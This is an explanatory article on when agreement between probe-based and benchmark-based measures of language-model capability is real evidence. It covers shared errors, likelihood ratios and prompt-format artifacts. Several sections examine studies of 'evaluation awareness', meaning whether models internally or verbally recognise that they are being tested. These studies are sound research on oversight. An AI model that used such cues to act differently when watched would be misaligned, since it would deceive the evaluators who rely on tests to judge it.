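# Correlated errors and shared artifacts between internal and behavioural measures of AI capability

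## What does it mean for an internal and a behavioural measure of a capability to agree?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers want to know what a given model can do, for instance whether it can recall facts or work through a long calculation, but they can't observe a capability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity inferred from things people can record. In this sense, a capability is what a model can do across a range of tasks, and any measurement of it could be wrong.

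A behavioural measure comes from the model's outputs, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items) with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of about 8,000 grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. An internal measure comes from the model's weights or from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The two measures can agree because both reflect a real capability, which is how people often interpret agreement. But they can also agree because both depend on the layout of the questions or on the same faulty answer key, and then the agreement is weak evidence about what the model can do.

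### How researchers train a probe

A model passes text through a stack of layers (26 in Google's small Gemma 2 2B). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation (1,024 numbers in the very small Qwen3-0.6B). People can't interpret these vectors just by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that uses an activation to predict some property of the text or of the model's coming answer.

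Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give about as plain an example as the field offers. They wanted to know whether a model's activations, after it has read a question and before it has written a word, already contain information about whether the answer will be right. They put trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA to six open models and saved the activations at the last token of each question. Then they let the model answer, and marked each answer 1 or 0 against the answer key. That gave them two piles of activations. They averaged each pile and drew a line from the average "wrong" vector to the average "right" one:

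w = μ_true − μ_false

The score of a new question with activation h is its position along that line, counted from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the "right" pile averaged (3, 1) while the "wrong" pile averaged (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activation (2.5, 4) is 0.5 past the midpoint in the direction of w, so it scores +0.5, on the "right" side. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both piles. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of dimensions, and about 160 questions were enough to give robust results.

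The researchers chose a layer by repeating the procedure at every second or fourth layer on 10,000 questions set aside for this choice and keeping the one with the highest AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, here a question the model got right above a question it got wrong. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC does not require a cut-off between "predicted right" and "predicted wrong", and high model accuracy on the questions does not by itself raise it.

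### What the probe learns to predict

An item's label is the value a probe learns to predict for it. Two probes on the same activations can support quite different claims if their labels differ, and three kinds of label are common in this literature.

One is the right answer. *LUMOS* (2026) presents each question to the model twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by an incorrect one, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. A high score shows that the activations differ between correct and incorrect answers. It leaves open whether the model would have produced the correct one by itself. (The separation from behaviour is not complete even here, because *LUMOS* takes the incorrect answers from the model's own generations where it can.)

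A probe can also be trained to predict whether this particular model answered correctly, as in the trivia experiment. The benchmark's grading then supplies the labels, so some agreement between the probe and the behavioural measure is built in. Agreement is more informative on questions outside the probe's training data, and more informative still on questions of another kind.

The label can also depend only on the dataset an item came from, regardless of the model's answers. For example, every GSM8K problem might be labelled "reasoning" and every item from a trivia set "memory".

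An experiment by Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, shows why the choice of probe labels matters. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327+471, recorded the activations at the equals sign, and balanced the set so that the model was wrong on about half the items. They then trained probes on the same activations, changing only the labels. Probes for the first digit of the model's own answer reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Probes for the first digit of the true sum also passed 90%, as did most of the probes for whether those two digits matched, where guessing would give 50%. A probe that tracked only what the model was about to write would have predicted the true digit about half the time, so the activations must hold some information about the true sum even when the model writes something else.

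Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe could have done the addition itself. The digits of the two numbers were already readable at layer 5, mostly with accuracy of 95% or more, but the true sum became readable only much deeper in the model. They cautiously interpret the probe as refining partial and noisy information about the result. Their simplest probe, a linear regression onto the digit, failed throughout, while logistic regression on the same activations worked, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing.

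The claim that a model "encodes correctness" could mean that a probe can recover the true sum or that a probe can detect the model's errors. Only the probe for errors predicts which benchmark items the model gets right.

### Items, tasks and models

"Agreement" is also ambiguous. Agreement across items means that, within one model, the probe predicts which items the model gets right. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA questions held back from training, but a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text, and no activations, reached 0.85. Transfer, the probe's performance on kinds of data it was not trained on, gives better evidence. On questions about the birth years of notable people, the trivia probe predicted the model's successes and failures better (0.72) than the text classifier did (0.63). On GSM8K both were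 close to chance, at 0.53 and 0.56. The probe therefore agrees with behaviour on factual recall, but apparently not beyond it.

Agreement across tasks means that the probe separates a benchmark's categories. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that each model studied has one direction in activation space that separates reasoning datasets from memory datasets across subjects, answer formats and languages, and interprets this direction as capturing reasoning capability. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3-0.6B, where a single direction did as well as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier based on word frequencies also did well, so the labels were still tied to vocabulary and subject matter. This kind of agreement also doesn't depend on performance, so a probe could separate the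 two groups perfectly in a model that gets every reasoning problem wrong.

An internal and a behavioural measure agree across models when the internal quantity rises or falls with the benchmark score from one model to the next. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, computed three internal quantities for eight open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One was the "entropy floor", the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that a model reaches on generic text. The other two describe how widely the activations spread over their available dimensions. All nine correlations with three benchmarks were negative, from −0.75 to −0.32, so models with less uncertainty and more compact activations tended to score higher. Only one correlation was statistically significant, even without correcting for the number of tests. The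 entropy floor also fell steeply with model size (r = −0.85), and bigger models generally do better on benchmarks, so size could explain the entropy floor's correlation with the scores. Eight models are too few to tell whether it does.

Agreement at one of these levels does not guarantee agreement at another. AUROC compares items within one model, so a weak model and a strong one can both have a probe at 0.8. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that an internal and a behavioural measure agreed on averages but hardly at all on individual prompts. The paper studies whether models register that they are under test, which is not a benchmark capability, but it makes the same kind of comparison. In all six of its models, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversation with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and the model sometimes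 stated in its output that it was under test. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could follow, both signals strengthened after the same stage. Across individual prompts, however, the correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than a random direction would give. Nobody could have inferred this from the averages, though part of the weak correlation may be a floor effect, since at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored zero for stated awareness, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

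### Why agreement looks like evidence

This reasoning comes from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that any test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. To find out how much of a score reflects the trait, researchers measure the same trait by different methods and look for convergence, or agreement between the results. They also measure different traits by the same method, because scores for different traits, such as honesty and poise, should not correlate too strongly.

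Campbell and Fiske's reanalysis of 1934 data on schoolchildren shows why both steps matter. Fellow pupils rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. A word-association test of courtesy correlated with the pupils' ratings of courtesy at only 0.13. The two ratings probably correlated so highly because pupils who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything. Without the test, the correlation could be mistaken for evidence that courteous children are honest.

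Agreement between two methods is evidence because unrelated methods are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If each method gives a false positive one time in ten and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same case one time in a hundred. In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) say that agreement works well as evidence when the property under study causes both results and each method adds separate errors. They also say that it can fail when the methods share a mistaken assumption. If the errors fall on the same items, agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

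Researchers have begun to apply the 1959 scheme directly to AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and checks, among other things, whether those assigned the same concept rank models in the same order. But all of its measures are behavioural. A probe seems closer to the dissimilar second method that Campbell and Fiske wanted, since it works on activations and can be computed before the model has answered. In the trivia experiment, though, the probe and the benchmark score were different instruments applied to the same questions, with the same presentation and grading.

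### Shared artifacts and common causes

A shared artifact is a feature of the items, labels, grading or analysis that affects both measures but is not the capability itself. Layout can be one. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote user requests in benchmark layout. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as benchmark questions. This shows only that layout affects the internal measure. Layout becomes a shared artifact when it also affects the behavioural score, as it can when four answer options allow a model to guess. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used open-ended questions for that reason.

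Some influences on both measures are not artifacts, and the clearest example is how often a fact occurred in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose data is public. They also measured how well a simple linear map could approximate the model's own step from one half to the other, by testing whether edits based on that map changed the model's answer as intended. The counts correlated with this internal measure at 0.82, and accuracy on the same kinds of fact followed the internal measure closely. Frequency is a real common cause here, because repeated exposure led the model both to learn the facts and to represent them in an orderly way. This kind of agreement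 is informative about the capability, and it should persist when the prompts are reworded, unlike agreement caused by their layout. But the two measures are not independent evidence, because the counts alone could have predicted a good part of both results. Frequency also affects the two measures unequally. In OLMo-7B's training data, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the model named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, while the internal measure for the same relation reached just 44%.

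## How much is agreement worth when two measures share errors?

Agreement supports the claim that a model has a capability only if agreement is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of agreement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before observing agreement by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

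Suppose a researcher has a benchmark and a probe for multi-step arithmetic, and each gives a positive or negative result for a given model. If the model has the capability, the benchmark is positive with probability 0.9 and the probe with probability 0.8. If the model lacks it, the benchmark is positive with probability 0.3 and the probe with probability 0.2 (their false positive rates). A positive benchmark result therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a positive probe result multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

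Two positives may be stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on how often both measures are wrong about the same model. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that among models that all have the capability, or all lack it, one measure's result carries no information about the other's. The probabilities then multiply, so both measures are positive with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the model has the capability and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if it doesn't. The ratio is 12.

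If the false positives tend to fall on the same models, double false positives happen more than 6% of the time. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, handle the same problem in medicine by adding a covariance c to the product of the two false positive rates, a result they credit to Vacek (1985):

P(both positive | capability absent) = f₁f₂ + c

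Independent errors mean c = 0. In this example c can't exceed 0.14, because the two measures can't both be falsely positive more often than the probe is by itself (0.20). For a researcher who starts from a prior probability of one half, the results are:

| Evidence | Probability if capability present | Probability if absent | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark positive | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 |
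| Probe positive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Both, independent errors | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Both, c = 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Both, complete overlap (c = 0.14) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 0.78 |

A covariance of 0.10 is a correlation of about 0.55 between the false positives, and it removes most of what the benchmark contributed. With complete overlap, the pair is worth less than the probe alone. That looks paradoxical until one asks what the benchmark adds once the probe is positive. In a model without the capability, the benchmark is now certain to be positive as well, while in a model with it the benchmark is positive only 90% of the time. A positive benchmark therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/1 and is slight evidence against the capability, an instance of what philosophers of science discuss as varied evidence that confirms less. (If the correct positives overlapped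 as fully as the false ones, the ratio would be 0.80/0.20 = 4, and the benchmark would add exactly nothing.)

Shared errors also change how to interpret disagreement. With independent errors, a positive probe and a negative benchmark give a likelihood ratio of 0.08/0.14 = 0.57, which counts mildly against the capability. At c = 0.10, this combination is rarer in models that lack the capability, because the two measures now mostly give false positives together. The ratio is then 0.08/0.04 = 2, which counts in favour of the capability.

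### How a shared cue makes errors overlap

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) models the cause of the covariance as a hidden feature of some cases that changes the accuracy of both tests. If a share q of the cases has the feature, and it raises the two false positive rates by d₁ and d₂, the covariance is q(1 − q)d₁d₂.

Suppose that one in five of the models without the capability is very familiar with the benchmark's layout. For these models the false positive rates are 0.90 for the benchmark and 0.80 for the probe, and for the rest they are 0.15 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.2, and the errors are independent within each group. Across both groups, however, the errors have a covariance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.09, which lowers the ratio from 12 to 4.8. This combined ratio describes neither group well. If familiarity makes no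 difference to models that have the capability, the ratio is 0.72/0.72 = 1 among the familiar models, so agreement gives no evidence of the capability, and 0.72/0.0075 = 96 among the others.

A weaker cue reduces the value of agreement much less. If half the models have the feature and it raises the benchmark's false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.4 and the probe's from 0.1 to 0.3, the covariance is only 0.01 and the ratio stays above 10. In the 2017 paper's simulations, ignoring the dependence also generally caused little bias, even with moderate effects. Because the covariance is proportional to the product of the two effects, a layout that changes the probe's reading but not the benchmark score creates no covariance, although it can make the probe less accurate.

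The errors of AI systems that do similar jobs can overlap strongly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models as graders on about 1,000 items with known labels. Two judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which a standard formula converts into 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In about half of the confusions on those items, judges wrongly answered "contradiction". A probe and a benchmark differ more from each other than two such judges do, so their errors may well overlap less. But a correlation of 0.39 between their false positives would cut the 12 in the example to about 5.5.

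### The same problem in correlations

Studies that compare many models usually report a correlation between an internal quantity and a benchmark score. Here the relevant property of each measure is its reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that comes from whatever it is supposed to measure. The rest is error. If each measure's errors are unrelated to the true values, the observed correlation has two parts:

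r = (true correlation) × √(rel₁ × rel₂) + (error correlation) × √((1 − rel₁)(1 − rel₂))

The true correlation is the one that the two measures would show if both were free of error. For example, two measures might each have a reliability of 0.6, with a true correlation of 0.2 and an error correlation of 0.7. The true correlation then contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the observed correlation, and shared error contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The observed correlation is therefore 0.40, and 70% of it comes from shared error.

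Correcting for random noise might make this overestimate worse. Random noise weakens correlations, so psychologists have a standard correction, due to Spearman. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* gives it as the observed correlation divided by √(rel₁ × rel₂). Here that is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, more than three times the true value of 0.2. The division enlarges the shared error along with the signal. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that Spearman's formula is right for simple additive errors that are uncorrelated, and that measurement error in general can inflate a correlation as well as weaken it.

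The correction is unstable even under the conditions it was designed for. In a small simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

Subtracting the shared error before dividing gives the true correlation in the example, (0.40 − 0.28)/0.60 = 0.20. But this requires knowing the error correlation, which nobody has observed.

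### Why two measures can't reveal their own shared errors

A yes-or-no benchmark and a yes-or-no probe have four possible combinations of results: both positive, only the benchmark positive, only the probe positive, or both negative. The shares of models in these four groups add up to 1, so only three of them are free to vary. But there are seven unknowns: the share of models that have the capability, each measure's true positive rate, each measure's false positive rate, and the covariance between the two measures' results, which can differ between models with the capability and models without it.

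The gap matters because very different situations can produce the same table. Suppose half of 1,000 models have the capability, and the measures have the accuracies from the example and independent errors. On average, 390 models are positive on both measures, 210 on the benchmark only, 110 on the probe only and 290 on neither. Now suppose none of the models has the capability. The benchmark gives false positives for 60% of them and the probe for 50%, with a covariance of 0.09 between these errors. Chance overlap gives 300 double positives on average and the covariance adds 90, so all four average counts are the same as before. Testing more models would not distinguish the two cases, because their expected shares are the same at any sample size.

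Dendukuri and Joseph faced this problem with data from 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada whom doctors had tested for an intestinal worm, *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive in 40 (25%) and a blood test in 125 (77%). The counts are equally consistent with a perfect stool examination and an infection rate of 25%, or a perfect blood test and a rate of 77%.

Dendukuri and Joseph therefore added expert opinion about the accuracy of both tests, in the form of prior probabilities. Assuming independent errors, the median estimate of the infection rate was 76%. Allowing for covariance raised it to 85%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 99%, and fixing the covariances at their largest possible values raised it to 91%. The priors influence such estimates no matter how many patients are tested, so the method makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't remove the need for them. The paper suggests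 using it as a sensitivity analysis, varying the covariance between plausible limits to see how far the conclusion moves. Someone with a probe and a benchmark can do the same. In the example, the answer ranges from 12 down to 3.6, even if the accuracies are known exactly.

Work on language models has found the same limit. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that models used as raters share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, so nobody can assume that their errors are independent. Without that assumption, their answers are consistent with a range of error rates. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) similarly works out which error correlations are logically consistent with two judges' unlabelled answers, which can be consistent with both independent and correlated errors.

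A tempting way out is to declare one measure correct and score the other against it, as researchers do when they use graded benchmark answers to evaluate a probe. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, show that the resulting bias can go in either direction. Let two tests each detect 80% of true cases and clear 80% of healthy people, with a covariance of 0.08 between their errors. Scored against the other test, the new one seems to detect 69% of cases when one person in ten is ill, and 89% when nine in ten are. With independent errors, the figure at the low rate of illness would be only 38%. So shared errors do raise the agreement, but the test may still look worse than it is. (A faulty grader can distort a probe's AUROC for related reasons.)

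### What a second population or a third test adds

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because many diseases have no gold standard, meaning a test that is practically free of error. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves it for two tests by giving both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population supplies three independent numbers, which gives six numbers for six unknowns (two disease rates and four error rates).

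Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, in a school district where they estimated that 2.7% of people had the disease and a sanatorium where they estimated that 72% did. They estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine missed 3.1%. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had confirmed, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%. This is encouraging, though much of the data behind the estimates came from the same sanatorium study as those patients.

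The count of six leaves out the covariances because Hui and Walter assume that the errors are independent. They call this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests hardly fit that description. They also assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Probes can violate this assumption badly. The trivia probe in the previous section predicted a model's successes well on TriviaQA but was close to chance on GSM8K, so trivia and mathematics questions can't serve as the two populations for that probe.

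Adding more populations doesn't remove the need for independence. Three populations supply nine numbers, as many as there are unknowns once the two covariances are included, but every population's table is a mixture of the same two tables, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. Seeing them mixed in new proportions never reveals those two tables unless we already know something about them, for instance that the errors within each are independent.

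The other option is to add a third test. Three tests give seven free numbers for seven unknowns (one rate of disease and six error rates), again assuming independence. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, apply this to three doctors who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. They estimate that readers 1 and 3 missed about a quarter of true cases and reader 2 missed 36%. Reader 2 might be less accurate or use different criteria, but Walter and Irwig point out that the figures are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes. Similarly, two probes trained on the same labels could share errors that make a sound behavioural test appear inaccurate.

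The three-test method can greatly underestimate error rates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, collects cases in which the truth was available for comparison, including an analysis of three hearing impairment tests by Pepe and Janes (2007) in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*. Assuming independent errors, the method estimated false positive rates of 13%, 13% and 31%, but against a gold standard they were 40%, 36% and 54%. The tests also missed more cases than estimated. Three positive results would multiply the odds of impairment by more than 100 under the estimated rates, but by only about 4 under the gold-standard rates, even if the errors are still treated as independent.

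Spencer also describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades, using three different wordings of the question. For two of the wordings, about a quarter of those with a D or F on record did not report it, but the method estimated that share at 1% or 2%. Presumably many of the same people concealed or forgot the grade both times.

The method fails in these cases because it looks for a hidden division of the cases that makes the tests independent within each part, and then treats that division as the truth. The division reflects everything the tests have in common, including shared mistakes. If we fit such a model to a benchmark and two probes that all respond to layout, the resulting "capability" estimate will partly reflect layout. Pepe and Janes conclude that the three-test estimates "have no basis" when conditional independence fails, and that researchers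 have to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

With four or more tests, the data contain more counts than the model needs, so the extra ones can be used to check the assumption that errors are independent. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, which used five tests for this bacterial infection, reports that 69 patients were positive on all five, whereas the independence assumption predicted 49. That excess suggests the model is wrong, but it doesn't identify which tests share errors or why. Albert and Dodd (2004) found in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that with a small number of tests, models with different patterns of dependence can fit the data about equally well, but choosing the wrong pattern biases the estimated error rates.

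Knowing the true answer for some cases helps more than further statistical modelling. According to the US National Institutes of Health, follow-up work by Albert and Dodd showed that with a gold standard for even a small percentage of cases, the estimated error rates barely depend on how the measures' errors are assumed to be related. A benchmark's answer key is not a gold standard in this sense, because whether an answer is right doesn't settle whether the model can do that kind of task. The nearest equivalent is probably a set of models whose abilities researchers know because they controlled the training, including some models that certainly lack the capability.

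## Can both measures be responding to the format of the prompt?

A prompt's format is its layout, meaning whether it has lettered options and how many, whether a passage comes before the question, and which stock phrases surround the question. Most benchmarks use one format for all their items. If a researcher takes each category of task from a different benchmark, the format identifies the category, and a probe can separate the categories perfectly without detecting the property they are named for.

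Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model, has distinct internal representations for three kinds of reasoning, taking 250 items from a different dataset for each. They used the logic benchmark LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from the premises), science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from observed cases), and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). LogiQA and ARC items have four options, and αNLI items have two. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe correctly identified the kind of reasoning for every item held back from its training. A second probe, trained to identify the dataset, was also always right, as expected, since the two sets of labels differ only in name.

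The number of options can't be the only cue, because the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. (The paper reports that the number of options alone predicts the kind of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, which looks like a mistake. A rule that used it could recognise every αNLI item and guess between the other two kinds, and it would be right two thirds of the time.)

Format can affect the behavioural measure too. Qwen3-14B answered 93.6% of the ARC items correctly, 91.2% of the αNLI items and 73.2% of the LogiQA items. But αNLI items have two options and the others have four, so random guessing gets half of the αNLI items right and only a quarter of the others. If the model guesses at random on every item it can't solve, then it could solve about 91% of the ARC items and 82% of the αNLI items, which widens the gap between them from two points to nine.

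A probe that recognised LogiQA items and nothing else would predict the model's right and wrong answers across all 750 items with an AUROC of 0.68, because the accuracies above imply that 67 of the model's 105 errors were on LogiQA. LogiQA may really be harder, in which case the prediction isn't purely an artifact. But within any one of the three datasets, the probe's AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because it only detects whether a question came from LogiQA.

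### Why subtracting the format can subtract the label

Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the effect of format statistically. For each item, they recorded the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They fitted a regression to predict the activations from these features, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on the residuals. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains all of the original separation.

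Regressing out a set of features that includes the source dataset will reduce a linear probe to chance whatever the activations represent, because the source dataset is also the label. Suppose one number in the activations really did measure deduction, with an average of 3 on the LogiQA items and 1 on the others. The regression would learn to predict those averages, and subtracting its predictions would leave an average of zero in all three groups. The same would happen to a number that responded only to LogiQA's layout. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe can't separate the groups, so the fall to chance doesn't show whether the probe had been detecting deduction or layout.

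Regressing out a nuisance feature can work when the feature and the label overlap only partly. Suppose 90 of 100 reasoning items are multiple-choice, compared with 10 of 100 memory items, and an activation is 1 for every reasoning item and 0 for every memory item. A regression on format alone predicts 0.9 for multiple-choice items and 0.1 for the rest. After subtracting these predictions, the reasoning items average 0.18 and the memory items −0.18, so 36% of the original difference remains. If the activation responded only to format, the residual would be zero for every item. Researchers can therefore use the residuals to distinguish the two cases, although the subtraction removes most of the genuine signal.

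If format and category have a correlation of ρ, the share of the difference that remains is 1 − ρ². In the example, ρ is 0.8. When source and category coincide, as they do in this study, ρ is 1 and none of the difference remains.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. That probably wouldn't settle the question. The probe could already distinguish LogiQA from ARC, which have the same number of options, so it would presumably still identify the datasets by their vocabulary. Response length is also an odd choice because it isn't part of the prompt. If deduction takes more steps than picking an explanation, controlling for length also removes some of the signal from deduction.

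They also ran a steering experiment, in which they added a vector to a model's activations while it wrote. The vector was the difference between the average activations for two kinds of reasoning. With it, 40.0% of previously wrong answers became right, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors of the same size. Five of the random vectors did at least as well, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286, far from significant.

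The experiment was too small to detect most moderate effects. It used at most 15 tasks, and on 15 tasks an eight-point difference is little more than one task. It also compared the real direction with only 20 random ones, so the p-value can't go below 1/21, or 0.048, even if the real direction beats all of them.

In the last piece of evidence, which is closer to behaviour, Sahoo and colleagues compared the text of each solution with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The best match was the intended kind 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They interpret this as a sign that the model uses much the same strategy throughout. The method could easily miss real differences because it depends on three handwritten descriptions. It also measures similarity using the model's own last-layer activations, so it isn't purely behavioural.

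The study shows that its perfect probe accuracy is not evidence for distinct reasoning types, because its design can't separate reasoning type from dataset. It doesn't show that the types are absent. The same problem affects any probe whose "reasoning" items all come from GSM8K and whose "memory" items all come from a trivia set.

### Crossing format with category

It is better to choose items so that format and category vary separately, as in a crossed design, where every category appears in every format. Devbunova used this design to study evaluation awareness, crossing two contexts (evaluation and deployment, meaning ordinary use) with two formats (benchmark and casual). The four sets and the main results are below. Percentages are the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

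| Context and format | Source of the prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | First turns of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT requests, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a test of reasoning about dialogues. Devbunova made the fourth set by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, turn user requests into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems while keeping their intent. The standard probe learned only from the first and third sets, the usual contrast in this literature.

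Prompt length could have confounded the result, because the benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the raw ShareGPT requests 113. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark prompts into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT requests for each bin, 1,076 in all. The standard probe still classified nearly all of the rewritten requests as evaluation at every layer reported. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than formal language. Some multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included an answer. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of those rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers, so removing them made the format effect stronger.

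The standard probe fails on both sets, but its 94.5% on rewritten requests is stronger evidence than its 0% on casual evaluation prompts. The 94.5% result is solid, though a question with four lettered options is a fair sign of a test and many people would also take it for one. The probe is wrong only about where the request came from. Each casual evaluation prompt is the opening turn of a dialogue without the question that made it a test item, and it isn't clear what in these prompts a model could recognise as an evaluation. Devbunova describes this set as a proxy.

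The proxy matters more for the second probe. Crossing format with context makes format useless as a cue, because the rule "benchmark layout means evaluation" is right for two of the four equal-sized sets and wrong for the other two. The probe trained on all four sets stopped relying on layout, and the share of rewritten requests it misclassified fell to 7.2%. Devbunova interprets this as the probe learning the context.

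But the probe could use another rule that is right for all four sets, treating ShareGPT requests as deployment and everything else as evaluation. Both deployment sets consist of ShareGPT requests, and neither evaluation set contains any. Testing it on a held-out 20% of the same pooled data can't reveal whether it uses this rule, because the rule works there too. The same request could even appear in training in one format and in the test in the other, unless the split kept the two versions together. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could again use length as a cue.

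In a harder test, reported in the paper's appendix, Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation, although all 920 are evaluation prompts, written as plain requests. The second probe had most likely learned to recognise MuTual. It is less likely that it missed the requests because they look like something a real user would ask, since it had classified every stray line of MuTual dialogue as evaluation, and those lines look no more like a test.

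So the crossing removed layout as a cue, but not the source. Removing the source as well requires each source to supply both categories. This is difficult for evaluation awareness, where a prompt's category depends largely on where it came from, but easier for capabilities. A researcher can write both an arithmetic problem and a question that only requires recall in three formats (multiple-choice question, open question and chatty message), then train the probe on two of the formats and test it on the third.

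### Do the models' own answers follow the format?

Format can produce false agreement only if it also affects the behavioural measure, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can. Open models judged whether a given text came from an evaluation or from deployment. The best of 37 models reached an AUROC of 0.714 on 500 chat transcripts, but the best reached only 0.622 on the four crossed sets from Devbunova. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491 and Gemma 2 9B from 0.676 to 0.508, both about chance. These two models called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, scoring above 0.9 on evaluation prompts in that format and near zero on deployment prompts in the same format.

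Devbunova probed the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the same kind of rewritten request, the standard probe was wrong 94.5% of the time and the model's own verdict was wrong nearly every time. The two measures almost always agree on these requests, and when they agree, they are almost always both wrong. Among benchmark-format prompts, the likelihood ratio for two positive results is therefore close to 1. This is probably the most direct evidence of a format artifact shared by an internal and a behavioural measure, though it concerns evaluation awareness and not a skill such as arithmetic.

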